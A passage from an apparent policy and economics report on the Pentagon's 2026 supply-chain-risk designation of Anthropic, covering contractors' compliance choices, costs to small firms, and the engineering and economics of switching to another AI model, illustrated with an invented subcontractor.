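This concession is hard to reconcile with the fear of sabotage. If Anthropic could poison a model, the obvious damage would be faults in the software the model writes, and those faults would matter most in national security systems. A department that really expected them would have wanted contractors to list and review the code Claude had written. Instead, the department mainly tried to stop further use of Claude, which makes more sense if its real objection was to the supplier.

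Section 4713 is stricter, because clause 52.204-30 covers anything used "as part of the performance" of a contract. A&O Shearman thought an aggressive official could apply that phrase to software written with Claude Code. The table gives the most likely answer for each of Tern's uses, though officials have not ruled on most of them.

| Tern's use of Claude | Section 3252 (struck down in August) | Clause 52.204-30 | A prime contractor's own form |
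|---|---|---|---|
| The Navy scheduler calls Claude to summarise notes | Probably allowed | Banned | Must disclose |
| Programmers write new Navy code with Claude | Allowed | Probably banned | Must disclose |
| Old Navy code that Claude drafted before the ban | Allowed | Probably allowed | Depends on the wording |
| Claude helped write the bid that won the contract | Allowed | Probably allowed | Depends on the wording |
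| The airline version calls Claude | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the wording |

The old code is probably safe under the clause because running it does not use Claude, and Tern broke no rule in writing it. The bid is probably safe because Tern wrote it before there was a contract to perform. Not every lawyer would rely on this reasoning, and Taft's warning about certifications covered both bids and code.

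A sensible form would ask when a contractor stopped using Claude, rather than whether Claude wrote any of its existing code. Tern can honestly state that nobody has used Claude on the Navy contract since a given date, because it can close the accounts and tell its programmers to stop. It can't say the same about whether any line in the scheduler came from Claude. If the department is worried about old code, it should ask for a security review, which would also catch mistakes made by people and by other models.

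### How contractors, cloud companies and customers reacted

Firms that depended on the Pentagon responded within days. Ten start-ups backed by J2 Ventures, a defence technology investor, had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Alexander Harstrick, J2's managing partner, said most of them held large defence contracts and were therefore "very strict" in interpreting the requirements. At that stage, they had little guidance beyond Hegseth's post. Lockheed Martin announced that it would follow the president's and the Pentagon's direction, according to Ground News' *Defense Contractors, Like Lockheed, Seen Removing Anthropic's AI After Trump Ban*, a summary of press reports.

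Microsoft, which also sells to the military, kept offering Claude. Its lawyers studied the designation and concluded that Claude could stay available through Microsoft's office software, GitHub and its AI platform to every customer except the Defense Department. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, did not immediately answer questions, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

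Microsoft's decision probably protected more firms than any other. Most companies that use Claude through a cloud provider have no ties to the military, but the big cloud providers do. If those providers had taken Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" literally, they would have had to stop offering Claude to all their customers, even a bakery that uses it to answer emails. In late April, the trade associations were still asking the appeals court whether a cloud platform counted as a military "partner" under Hegseth's post.

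Outside defence, the best evidence comes from Anthropic itself. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to express fear and confusion about the orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, switched to a rival model to serve the Food and Drug Administration. The government did not dispute these facts. But Anthropic was choosing examples to prove that it had suffered harm, and the customers who expressed fear did not necessarily cancel.

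It is hard to say whether the FDA partner over-complied. Neither post clearly covered its work for the FDA. But the health department, which includes the FDA, had already cut off its own staff's access to Claude, so a contractor still using Claude for the department might well have expected trouble.

Anthropic also told the court that if all the restrictions stood, it expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall short by "multiple billions of dollars". The company needed to show serious harm to win an injunction, so the upper end of this wide range deserves some doubt. In April, Anthropic announced that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. That growth does not refute the forecast, because the injunction had stopped most of the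 restrictions after four weeks, but it does show that too few worried customers left to stop the company growing very fast.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court, in refusing a stay in April, accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". But the court treated the damage as confined to one company. Two weeks later, trade associations filed a brief partly in answer to this, saying that their members faced terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and products they had to re-engineer, and that some had found no adequate substitute for certain uses of Claude. In some cases a replacement as secure as the original would take at least six months to develop.

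The brief is good evidence that these things happened, but it gives little indication of how often. The associations named no company, counted no terminated contracts and gave no total cost. They also mainly represent technology firms, which use AI far more than a company that makes bolts for the Navy. The judges were right to want more than Anthropic's own losses before suspending a security measure, but they were wrong to treat those losses as the whole cost, because contractors also had to pay to search their systems, even if they found no Anthropic products.

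### Why a firm drops a supplier it could keep

A small model shows why over-compliance can be rational. Suppose Tern earns D = $5 million a year from defence work. Claude is worth v = $200,000 a year to it in work the ban does not cover, such as the airline version of its scheduler. Tern thinks that if it keeps Claude anywhere, officials will, with probability q, enforce the broad reading in Hegseth's post and end its defence work.

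If Tern keeps Claude in the airline version, it gains v but faces an expected loss of q × D. It should therefore drop Claude everywhere when

qD > v.

With these numbers, the two sides are equal when q is 4% ($200,000 ÷ $5 million). The owner could be 95% sure the broad reading is wrong and still do better by removing Claude. A vague threat can therefore work even if officials never enforce it or intend to.

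The model also explains Microsoft's behaviour. Selling Claude to ordinary customers is worth a great deal to Microsoft, so v is high, and its lawyers could tell it that q was low. A start-up that depends on defence contracts is in the opposite position. But J2's companies may have had no choice to make outside defence, since Harstrick spoke only of their defence uses and many may do little other work.

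The 4% figure is probably too low, because D is revenue and a firm that loses a contract also stops paying some of the costs of the work. If Tern makes a 10% profit on its Navy work and could cut every related cost at once, it would lose only $500,000, and q would have to exceed 40% before Tern dropped Claude everywhere. A thirty-person firm cannot lay off staff or replace the lost work that quickly, so the true threshold is between 4% and 40%. Losing several years of contracts would lower it.

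Days after Hegseth's post, Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* compared his commercial ban to the company-wide Huawei rule, which Congress had explicitly authorised, and noted that his ban had no comparable authorisation. In March the government confirmed in court that it would not terminate contractors for using Claude in other work. By April, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*, the commercial ban had no legal effect. Formal enforcement had become very unlikely.

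Firms should then have gone back to using Claude in their commercial work if q were all that mattered, but Blank Rome's advice in Law360 to consider dropping Anthropic entirely came months later. One reason for such caution is the quiet enforcement that Judge Rita Lin described, since a contractor that loses a bid seldom learns whether its AI supplier was a factor. Officials also kept raising the subject. In early September, Emil Michael posted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for the department and the defence industry, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

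The other reason is missing from the model. Besides maintaining two versions of its product, a firm that keeps Claude only for commercial work has to separate its staff's accounts and be able to prove that it has done so. If all this costs s a year, the firm drops Claude everywhere when

qD + s > v.

With q at 1%, Tern's expected loss is $50,000. It would still drop Claude if the cost of separation exceeded $150,000, roughly what one programmer costs per year. Clear legal advice can bring q close to zero but does little to reduce s.

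Banks have faced the same choice under sanctions for much longer, so their behavior is a way to check this reasoning. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay US authorities nearly $9 billion for moving money for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients. Many banks afterwards closed accounts that no sanction covered, including those of charities and money-transfer firms working in risky countries. This fits the model, since a charity's account earns a bank very little and a penalty can be enormous.

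Trade data also suggest over-compliance with sanctions. In *Friendly Fire* (2020), Matthieu Crozet and Julian Hinz studied the sanctions that Western countries and Russia imposed on each other from 2014. Most of the exports that Western countries lost were goods Russia had not embargoed. The West's own export bans covered some of those goods, so the finding is not an exact measure of over-compliance, but banks' reluctance to finance any trade with Russia probably caused much of the loss.

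Banks also stayed cautious after the law changed. A nuclear agreement lifted many sanctions on Iran in January 2016. That May, US Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London to assure them that legitimate business was allowed. HSBC's chief legal officer replied in a newspaper article that the bank had no intention of doing new business in Iran. Other US sanctions on Iran remained, so banks had some reason for caution. Contractors likewise have an assurance about Hegseth's post, but a narrower ban remains. Many will probably keep their commercial work free of Claude for as long as the Section 4713 designation lasts.

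The comparison is limited because banks had watched a competitor pay billions, whereas no defence contractor is publicly known to have lost a contract for using Claude in unrelated work. Under the model, widespread over-compliance would be rational, and a lawyer's advice and a few press reports suggest that some occurred, but nobody has counted how many firms stopped using Claude for such work.

### Who pays

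The government may end up paying for part of the work of removing Claude, because a contractor can ask for an equitable adjustment (a higher price or a later deadline) when the government changes what a contract requires. Mayer Brown told contractors to record the technical effects, added labour and delay before committing to remove Claude, since those records could support a claim.

How much a firm recovers depends on its contract. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, common in military research, the government pays the firm's allowable costs as they arise, so taxpayers bear much of the expense of replacing Claude. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm pays unless it wins an adjustment. To win one, it can argue that the order did not exist when it set its price and that the contracting officer had to modify the contract to apply it, even if an official objects that the firm had already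 agreed to obey supply chain orders.

Tern has a harder time recovering its costs because it has no contract with the Navy. It normally has to ask the aerospace firm to include those costs in the firm's claim, and the firm may not want to argue with its biggest customer over a subcontractor's $100,000. Tern cannot recover the cost of over-compliance from anyone. No official ordered it to take Claude out of the airline version, so the government has no change to pay for. The same is true if Tern signs a prime contractor's form that requires more than the clause does.

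Stop-work orders hurt a contractor's cash flow first. Under the standard clause, the government can halt work for up to ninety days and settle the extra costs later, provided the contractor asks in time. Suppose ten of Tern's thirty employees had been working on one of the projects that the National Nuclear Security Administration paused, and each cost $12,000 a month. A three-month pause would cost Tern $360,000 in pay, which it would have to cover before receiving any adjustment. That might put Tern out of business, though Lockheed Martin could easily absorb it.

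Firms also risk liability for a wrong answer. Many of the prime contractors' questionnaires ended by citing the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to lie to the government knowingly and wilfully, so an honest mistake does not qualify. The False Claims Act is the more realistic danger because it also covers reckless disregard for the truth and lets the government recover three times its loss. It can also reach a subcontractor whose false answer leads the prime contractor to bill for non-compliant work.

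The wording of the certificate therefore matters, because a small firm that signs quickly to please its customer can take on a serious risk without having used Claude at all. If Tern's owner checks the invoices and signs a statement that a reasonable inquiry found no Anthropic products, that statement was true when signed, even if Claude later turns up in the help-desk software. If the owner does the same search but signs a statement that the firm has done a comprehensive audit, that statement was false when signed, even if Tern has never used Claude.

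### Why it weighs more on small firms

Legal fees are probably not the main problem. Ten hours of advice on each of three prime contractors' forms, at $500 an hour, would cost Tern $15,000, which is annoying but affordable for a firm with $5 million in defence revenue. A small firm also has fewer systems to search than a large one.

The heavier burdens come from dependence and weak bargaining power. Tern may lose most of its income if it loses a single customer, while a large contractor that loses one programme has others. This raises D relative to v for Tern and makes dropping Claude everywhere more attractive. A large contractor can also refuse a badly worded certificate, or write a better one and send it to its suppliers. Tern has to accept the forms it gets from contractors above it and has little influence over the software companies below it. A large firm that keeps Claude in its commercial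 products can put a separate team on the defence version, but Tern has only twelve programmers for all its work.

The timing was also worse for small firms. The court rulings came on 27 August and 25 September, on either side of the department's deadline, and they disagreed. A large firm could afford to prepare for both outcomes, but Tern had to choose one. In National Law Review's *The Government’s Attempted Anthropic Ban* (3 August 2026), lawyers advised contractors to review their use of Claude without waiting for a final decision. That proved right, because the designation that still bound contractors survived in the appeals court.

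These disadvantages added to a long decline in the number of small defence suppliers. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in 2021 that the number of small businesses winning Defense Department contracts fell by 43% between 2011 and 2020, although the department's total spending with small businesses rose. The decline had many causes, including larger contracts and mergers, and the figure excludes subcontractors like Tern. It still suggests that the department's business was shifting towards fewer, larger suppliers before the Anthropic orders. Each new certification gives small firms with commercial customers another reason to leave the defence market.

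### Small firms that gained

Some small companies benefited from the ban because they sold what the Pentagon suddenly wanted. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported a surge of calls from generals and investors. Smack Technologies, a 19-person start-up in El Segundo, California, makes software that shortens military planning. It had held a Marine Corps contract since March 2025 and delivered a working prototype that October. Its chief executive, Andrew Markoff, found officials much keener after the Anthropic dispute, when they asked for demonstrations and ways to move faster.

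EdgeRunner AI signed a Space Force contract within weeks of the dispute becoming public, after waiting more than a year for it. Its chief executive, Tyler Saltsman, had "a sneaky suspicion" that the dispute had helped but could not prove it. Second Front, which helps technology firms meet the requirements for secure Pentagon networks, reported a large increase in demand. Its business grows whichever AI supplier the department chooses, since each new one needs the same approvals.

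These executives were talking about their own companies while investors were paying attention, so their accounts are probably somewhat optimistic. Meetings and demonstrations also may not lead to revenue. EdgeRunner's contract is the firmest evidence in the report, but the company had already waited a year for it and might have received it in March anyway. The larger gains went to OpenAI, Google and xAI, which took over the classified work that Claude had done.

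The small firms that gained from the orders were not the ones that lost. Tern's programmers can't become an AI company, and Smack's new meetings don't help a subcontractor rebuilding its scheduler. The firms that gained also took on some of the risk that had just hurt Anthropic. A 19-person firm that depends on the Pentagon would find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse a contract term, and harder still to pay for two lawsuits afterwards.

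## What it takes to replace one AI model with another

Tern Software can change its programmers' coding assistant far more easily than the model in its scheduler that summarises notes for repair crews. To replace that model, Tern has to list every use, choose a candidate, adapt its prompts (the written instructions sent with each request) and connections, and rebuild anything it custom-trained. It then has to test the result, get approval, run both models side by side, switch over and retrain staff. Little of this work is programming. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) collected 5,139 changes on GitHub in which programmers replaced models that vendors were retiring. Where the application only sent prompts, the median change added six lines.

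### Finding the uses and choosing a candidate

Any use of the model that Tern misses will stop working on the day Tern's access ends, or will make its certification wrong. Tern can easily search its own code, since programmers had written the model's name directly into the code in 94% of Kim's cases. In 26% of cases, they had to change three or more files. The slow part is waiting for software suppliers to say what their products run on.

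*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Verint, which makes call-centre software, chose a new model when it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Eleven models passed Verint's checks on privacy, licensing and cost. The team immediately dropped two that could not reliably produce XML, the structured text that Verint's software reads. It dropped three more because it could not be confident that they answered better than the old model, and another because it was slow.

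Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the most correct answers but was available in only one of the four regions outside the United States that Verint had to cover. Verint therefore chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as its main model and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work with files. A defence contractor probably could not use Qwen, because Section 1532 also covers Chinese AI other than DeepSeek's.

### The call works, but the answers change

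Many vendors accept requests in the format OpenAI uses, so Tern may be able to connect a new model by changing an address and a name. The shared format specifies how to send a request and where to find the reply, but not what the reply contains. Requests also sometimes fail. Kim found replacement models that rejected an old setting, such as the limit on an answer's length.

A call that succeeds but returns a different kind of output can do more harm than one that fails, because nobody gets an error message. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test in which several versions of Claude received the same prompts. One version wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. These differences appeared even among models from one vendor, and either could break a program that expects the old format.

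Researchers disagree about how much a firm loses by reusing its old prompts. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that extract details such as colour and screen size from Amazon product listings. It found that task descriptions carried over well, while rules about output format and vendors' own conventions needed rewriting. On 128,000 labelled examples, Amazon's Nova Lite scored 75.05% with the reused prompt and 76.61% with one that experts rewrote for it. The score combines the share of correct details the model found with the share of its answers that were correct. For Claude 4 Sonnet, automated rewriting added about half a point and tripled the cost per item.

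Venkataraman and colleagues put rewriting prompts by hand at 60 person-days per model, compared with two using their automated method. They give 60 for every model, so it is probably an estimate. At that rate, Tern would need three of its twelve programmers for four weeks. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio took a couple of months to make its first forced change of model, then cut this to a couple of weeks by running its tests first and rewriting only the prompts that failed. Verint also tried rewriting prompts, both by hand and automatically, and saw no clear improvement.

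In *PromptBridge* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues measured a much bigger loss. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B solved 68.70% of a set of programming problems with a prompt tuned for GPT-5 and 79.47% with one tuned for Llama itself. They were introducing a tool that translates prompts between models, so a large gap helped their case, but heavily tuned prompts may well transfer less well than plain ones. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the prompt that helped its own model most made five of the seven other models worse, while another model's prompt improved all seven. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), shortened example prompts usually worked on other open models, but one made for a Qwen model worked on none of the other five.

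An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and decides what it sees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the tasks in one coding benchmark depending on the harness, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). A harness developed with one model also seems to help others. In *MemoHarness* (2026), one tuned on GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models tested, by 9.8 percentage points on average. In *Harness^2* (2026), one refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash helped three other models, by 0.3 to 17.3 points.

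These results are consistent with those of Wang and colleagues. The harness researchers compared a borrowed set-up with the new model's basic one, while Wang and colleagues compared a borrowed prompt with the best one they could find for the new model. A borrowed set-up can beat the basic one and still fall short of the best.

Tern mainly needs to know whether the new model does as well as the old one in the existing set-up. Wang and colleagues tested this on a coding system with four agents. Moving all four from GPT-4o to Llama lowered the system's score from 92.68% to 87.59%, but moving only the planning agent lowered it to 92.07%. A firm with several agents can therefore start with the one whose replacement lowers performance least.

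Custom-trained parts can rarely be reused with a new model. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a firm's own examples, and the result works only with that model. In Kim's data, the median change for a fine-tuned application added 693 lines, although there were only 62 such changes. Soft prompts, which are instructions stored as learned numbers instead of words, also become obsolete when the underlying model changes, according to Zhao, Gao and colleagues in *Don't Start Over*. How long it takes to replace these parts depends mostly on whether the firm kept its training examples. If it did, it can retrain on the new model, but otherwise it has to collect them again.

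### Five hundred test cases

Suppose Tern has an evaluation set of 500 old notes, and a mechanic spent 25 hours, or three minutes a note, writing down the correct part and fault for each. Tern runs both models on the set with the same prompts.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 415 | 55 | 470 |
| Old model wrong | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 430 | 70 | 500 |

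The number of correct results falls by 40, from 470 out of 500 (94%) to 430 (86%). But 70 results change, because 55 former successes now fail and 15 former failures now succeed. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Tern's negative flip rate is 55 out of 470, or 11.7%.

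The changed results matter because Tern built its checks around the old model's mistakes. Most of those involved part numbers, so the scheduler holds back any summary with a part number until a person has looked at it. That rule caught 25 of the old model's 30 errors. Suppose it also catches 12 of the 15 old errors that remain, but only 10 of the 55 new ones, which mostly come from notes that describe two faults at once. Then 48 errors reach the repair crews instead of five. The score drops by eight percentage points, and the crews see almost ten times as many mistakes.

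Better prompts might raise the new model's score to 475 out of 500, above the old model's. But if 20 of the 25 remaining errors were ones the old model didn't make, the old rule could still miss most of them. Tern should therefore read the failures as well as count them, and redesign its checks before it switches.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found the same pattern in real models. They ran each of 900 benchmark questions 50 times on each of three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even where the total score rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions became reliably worse, meaning that the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and by more than chance could explain. They chose benchmarks that were neither trivial nor hopeless for the models, so easier work would probably show fewer changes. On the other hand, they studied upgrades within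 one company's range, while a ban forces a move to another company.

Tern should not trust a single run. When Xu and Wu picked one answer per question at random, they saw 175 apparent new failures, but only 87 were reliable, and they missed 115 of the 202 reliable ones. Tern should rerun its 55 failures several times before anyone rewrites a prompt to fix them, and rerun some of the successes too.

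Marking rules can also change the result. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marker ignored small differences in format. The strict score is the right one for Tern because a program reads the model's output, but a few lines of code that tidy the answer may be enough to fix a loss like that.

Some losses are much larger. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that one prompt for judging whether documents are relevant to a search got 28.0% of its formerly correct judgments wrong after a move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that performance on requirements missing from the prompt was almost twice as likely to drop sharply after an update as performance on written ones. One minor update to GPT-4o made it 48%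 less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. If repair crews rely on short summaries that Tern never requested, Tern should find this out while it still has the old model.

Tern cannot avoid the testing by predicting which answers will change. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs, including the model's own confidence, on updates to open-weight models, and none worked across all tasks and models. Most of them also require access to the model's internals, which a customer of a hosted model doesn't have.

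The time testing takes depends mainly on marking. Running 500 notes through a model ten times takes little computing, but marking the 5,000 answers by hand at a minute each would take 83 hours. Verint used another model as a marker and checked its marks against people's. On Verint's own questions, the best marker passed about 90% of the answers that people judged correct, but also about 37% of the wrong ones. Verint had to adjust its comparisons for these errors, and a firm that didn't could choose the wrong model.

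### Approval, parallel running and the switch

Security approval may take longer than the engineering, as it did at the Pentagon, but it takes up little of the programmers' time. The Navy may have accepted the scheduler with Claude in it and may want to review the new version. Tern should ask the Navy about this as soon as it has a likely replacement model, even if testing might later rule it out.

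While it waits, Tern can send each live note to both models and show crews only the old model's summary. The rarer the errors Tern wants to catch, the longer this parallel run has to last. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in a thousand notes, Tern has to process about 3,000 notes. At 200 notes a day, that takes 15 working days.

A ban makes this step awkward because Tern may use the old model only until the deadline. Before then, it should save the old model's answers to the evaluation set and to a few weeks of live notes, so that it can still compare the two models afterwards. It should also check that its customer's form does not prohibit keeping those answers.

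The switch takes minutes, and Tern can limit the damage by moving one customer first. It can't go back to the old model after the deadline if something goes wrong, so it should switch several weeks early. It also has to retrain the crews, who, like the Pentagon's staff, will be used to Claude's mistakes. The 55 new failures are good training material. A briefing takes an hour, but the crews will need weeks of work to learn the new model's weak points.

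### What a gateway solves

A model gateway is software that sits between a firm's programs and the AI vendors and routes each request to a model. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the one at PayPal, which serves more than 12,000 developers and over 100 models. The gateway holds the vendors' access keys, enforces budgets and translates between vendors' formats. An administrator can change the vendor behind a model without changing the applications. The gateway also records who sent each request, so PayPal could quickly list its own uses of a banned model and block them in one place. It would not detect a banned model built into software that PayPal had bought.

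Translation between formats is imperfect. Sasidharan and colleagues avoid full translation where they can because it might drop features that only one vendor offers. Google's Gemini attaches a signature to each request to use a tool and requires it back on the next turn, but some agent programs discard it. PayPal's engineers worked around this by hiding the signature inside an identifier that the programs always return.

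If a vendor is unreachable, the gateway retries once at another endpoint. It does not yet switch to a different model automatically, though PayPal is working on this. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that a system holding every vendor's credentials is a tempting target. They evaluated speed and reliability, but not whether answers stayed as good after a change of vendor, so PayPal's teams would still need evaluation sets to check quality.

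A firm of thirty people would more likely use someone else's gateway, and would have to trust its operator. Such gateways can silently cut off the start of a long conversation or switch models, according to *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026). If the gateway silently switched to a banned model, Tern's certification would be wrong even though no one at Tern had done anything.

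Kim's evidence on gateways is mixed. Only 3% of the changes were in code that already had a gateway or similar layer, and 70% of those came after the old model had shut down, about the same share as in code without one. Kim concludes that such a layer makes the fix smaller, but the median fix added 20 lines in code that had the layer and eight in code that didn't, perhaps because larger applications are more likely to have one.

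### When everyone moves at once

Suppose a banned vendor has 40% of a market and two rivals have 30% each. If all its customers leave and split evenly between the rivals, each rival's demand rises by two-thirds. The computers that served those customers still exist, but they belong to the banned vendor or its cloud partners, and someone has to reassign them. Small American carriers had a similar problem when they all ordered replacements for Huawei equipment at the same time.

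AI vendors usually cope with heavy demand by limiting how many requests each customer may send, and a badly written program can make this worse. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated a vendor failing during 100 simultaneous conversations. When the software retried at fixed intervals, the retries kept requests above the backup vendor's limit and locked everyone out. Waiting longer after each refusal and adding a random delay fixed this, because the retries no longer all arrived at once. Tern should build this in, and ask its new vendor for a higher limit before the deadline, when many others will be asking too.

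### Agents in the middle of a job

An agent may work for days and keep a record of what it has done, which engineers call its state. If Claude becomes unavailable while a Tern agent is halfway through moving an airline's maintenance records, the new model needs that state to continue. Pandey and Singh found that a replacement model recalled an earlier fact in 99.2% of 750 simulated failures when it received the whole conversation, and in almost none when it received only the last message. They work for a gateway company, and sending only the last message was a weak alternative to test against, because by their own account existing gateways forward the request unchanged, and that request normally contains the whole conversation.

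In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped open-weight models partway through sequences of linked shopping, travel and web-search tasks, passing the old model's record to the new one. The new model tended to copy the old one's habits, such as how it worded searches and whether it checked its work. Weaker models usually did better after inheriting a stronger model's record, and stronger models did worse after inheriting a weaker one's.

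The best way to hand over work depends on whether the new model is larger or smaller than the old one. When the small Qwen3.5-4B took over from the larger Qwen3.5-27B, it scored 28.6 with the full record and 14.7 with a summary. When the larger model took over from the smaller one, it scored 23.7 with the full record and 29.9 with a summary. A firm that a ban forces from a strong model to a weaker one should probably hand over the full record. If it has the choice, it should let running jobs finish on the old model and start new ones on the replacement.

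### Retirement as practice

AI vendors regularly retire old models, so their customers already have some practice replacing them. Verint does so roughly once a year. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days.

In Kim's data, an estimated 82% of genuine changes came after the old model had shut down. Reviewers classed only 40% of these late changes as repairs, so a late change does not always mean that something had broken. But some failures lasted for weeks because the software hid them, as when an application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

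Contractors officially had six months' notice after the Anthropic designation. Similar notice did not help much in four OpenAI retirements, where between 59% and 97% of the changes in public GitHub projects came late. Only about one in seven changes came late when OpenAI gave a year's notice for another service. Projects that had been through a retirement before were late just as often the next time, though they fixed the problem sooner. Many of these projects were probably hobbies, and a contractor facing penalties would no doubt be more careful.

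Replacing a retired model also gives firms little practice at the hardest parts of a ban. Only 8% of the changes in Kim's data moved to another company's model, and fewer than 5% mentioned any kind of evaluation. Most programmers simply replaced the old model's name with the vendor's recommended successor, which a ban would also rule out. Firms could prepare better by testing at least one other company's model on the same evaluation set as the successor each time a model is retired, which takes little extra work once the set exists.

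## When a second AI vendor is worth its cost

A firm can test a rival model at little cost each time its vendor retires an old one, but keeping that rival under contract, with adapted prompts and a working connection, costs money every year. In most years the firm will not need it. Whether this is worth paying for depends on how likely a cut-off is and how much harm the backup would prevent.

### Four ways to prepare

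Tern Software, the imaginary thirty-person subcontractor, could prepare for losing the model in its scheduler in four ways.

- It could keep one vendor and write an exit plan. Tern would list every use of the model, pick a likely replacement, and store its evaluation set where the vendor cannot delete it. It would adapt nothing until it had to.
- It could keep a tested second vendor. Tern would sign a contract, adapt its prompts and run the evaluation set every few months, while all live work stayed with the main vendor.
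- It could use several vendors live, sending part of the daily work to each.
- It could hold an open-weight model in reserve. Tern would download the weights, practise running them on a rented server, and rent a bigger one if it lost its hosted model.

The table compares these options with doing nothing. The figures in the table and in the calculations that follow are invented. They are based on a cost to Tern of $8,000 for each working day without the model, mostly from extra staff time and late deliveries. The yearly costs are mainly for programmers' time, at $12,000 a month.

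| Option | Yearly cost | Working days lost in a cut-off | Cost of moving | Total cost of one cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | $0 | 45 | $150,000 | $510,000 |
| One vendor and an exit plan | $12,000 | 25 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Open-weight model in reserve | $75,000 | 10 | $35,000 | $115,000 |
| Tested second vendor | $60,000 | 5 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Several vendors live | $110,000 | 1 | $5,000 | $13,000 |

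The open-weight model costs more than the second vendor because Tern has to learn to run it. Recovery also takes longer, since Tern would need to set up a larger server and probably rework more prompts.

### The break-even

Let p be the chance of a cut-off in a given year, L the loss per day of interruption, T1 and T2 the days lost without and with a second vendor, and M and m the matching costs of moving. A firm that has not prepared expects to lose p × (T1 × L + M) a year. A firm with a second vendor pays a fixed yearly cost, c, and expects to lose p × (T2 × L + m). Readiness pays when

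c + p(T2 × L + m) < p(T1 × L + M),

which rearranges to

p > c / ((T1 − T2)L + M − m).

If Tern is cut off, a second vendor saves it $450,000, made up of $320,000 for 40 days at $8,000 a day and $130,000 on the move. The second vendor costs $60,000 a year, or 13.3% of that saving, so it pays for itself if Tern expects a cut-off more often than about once every seven and a half years. The table compares Tern with a large firm, also invented.

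| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of readiness (c) | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Loss per day (L) | $8,000 | $80,000 |
| Days lost without and with a second vendor (T1, T2) | 45, 5 | 45, 5 |
| Cost of moving without and with one (M, m) | $150,000, $20,000 | $400,000, $40,000 |
| Break-even chance per year | 13.3% | 3.4% |

The large firm loses ten times as much as the small one on each day of a cut-off, but pays only twice as much to keep a second vendor ready, because marking 500 test answers takes about the same time whatever the size of the business. A large firm should therefore keep a second vendor even if it expects a cut-off only once in thirty years, while a small firm can reasonably decide against one.

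The 13.3% also overstates the case for the second vendor, because it comes from a comparison with doing nothing. An exit plan costs Tern $12,000 a year and saves $210,000 in a cut-off, so it pays if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 5.7%. Moving from the exit plan to the second vendor costs another $48,000 a year and saves another $240,000, so it pays only if that chance is above 20%. Using several vendors live would cost $50,000 a year more than the tested second vendor and save $47,000 more in a cut-off, so it never pays as insurance. A firm should do it only if different models are better at different parts of its work.

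Nobody knows the true value of p. Between 2023 and 2026 the US government banned one of the three leading American AI developers (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic). One ban in twelve vendor-years is about 8% a year. At that rate, Tern's expected yearly cost is about $41,000 with no preparation, $36,000 with an exit plan and $65,000 with a second vendor. One event is a poor basis for an estimate, and a ban isn't the only way to lose a vendor, but the exit plan would remain Tern's cheapest choice at any p between 5.7% and 20%.

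If the order gives Tern enough notice to finish moving before its access ends, Tern loses no days and the second vendor saves only the $130,000 on the move. The threshold then rises to 46%. A second vendor mainly protects against a cut-off that comes faster than the firm can test a replacement, as happened at the Department of Health and Human Services.

But a second vendor can also cover for ordinary outages. If that saved Tern $20,000 a year, the break-even point would fall to 8.9%. The formula also treats a dollar lost in a disaster like any other dollar. Without preparation, Tern would lose $510,000, a tenth of its yearly defence revenue, perhaps in the same months that its customers were deciding whether to renew. An owner who thinks that could close the firm should pay for readiness even if the risk is below the break-even point, much as people buy fire insurance that costs more than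 their expected loss.

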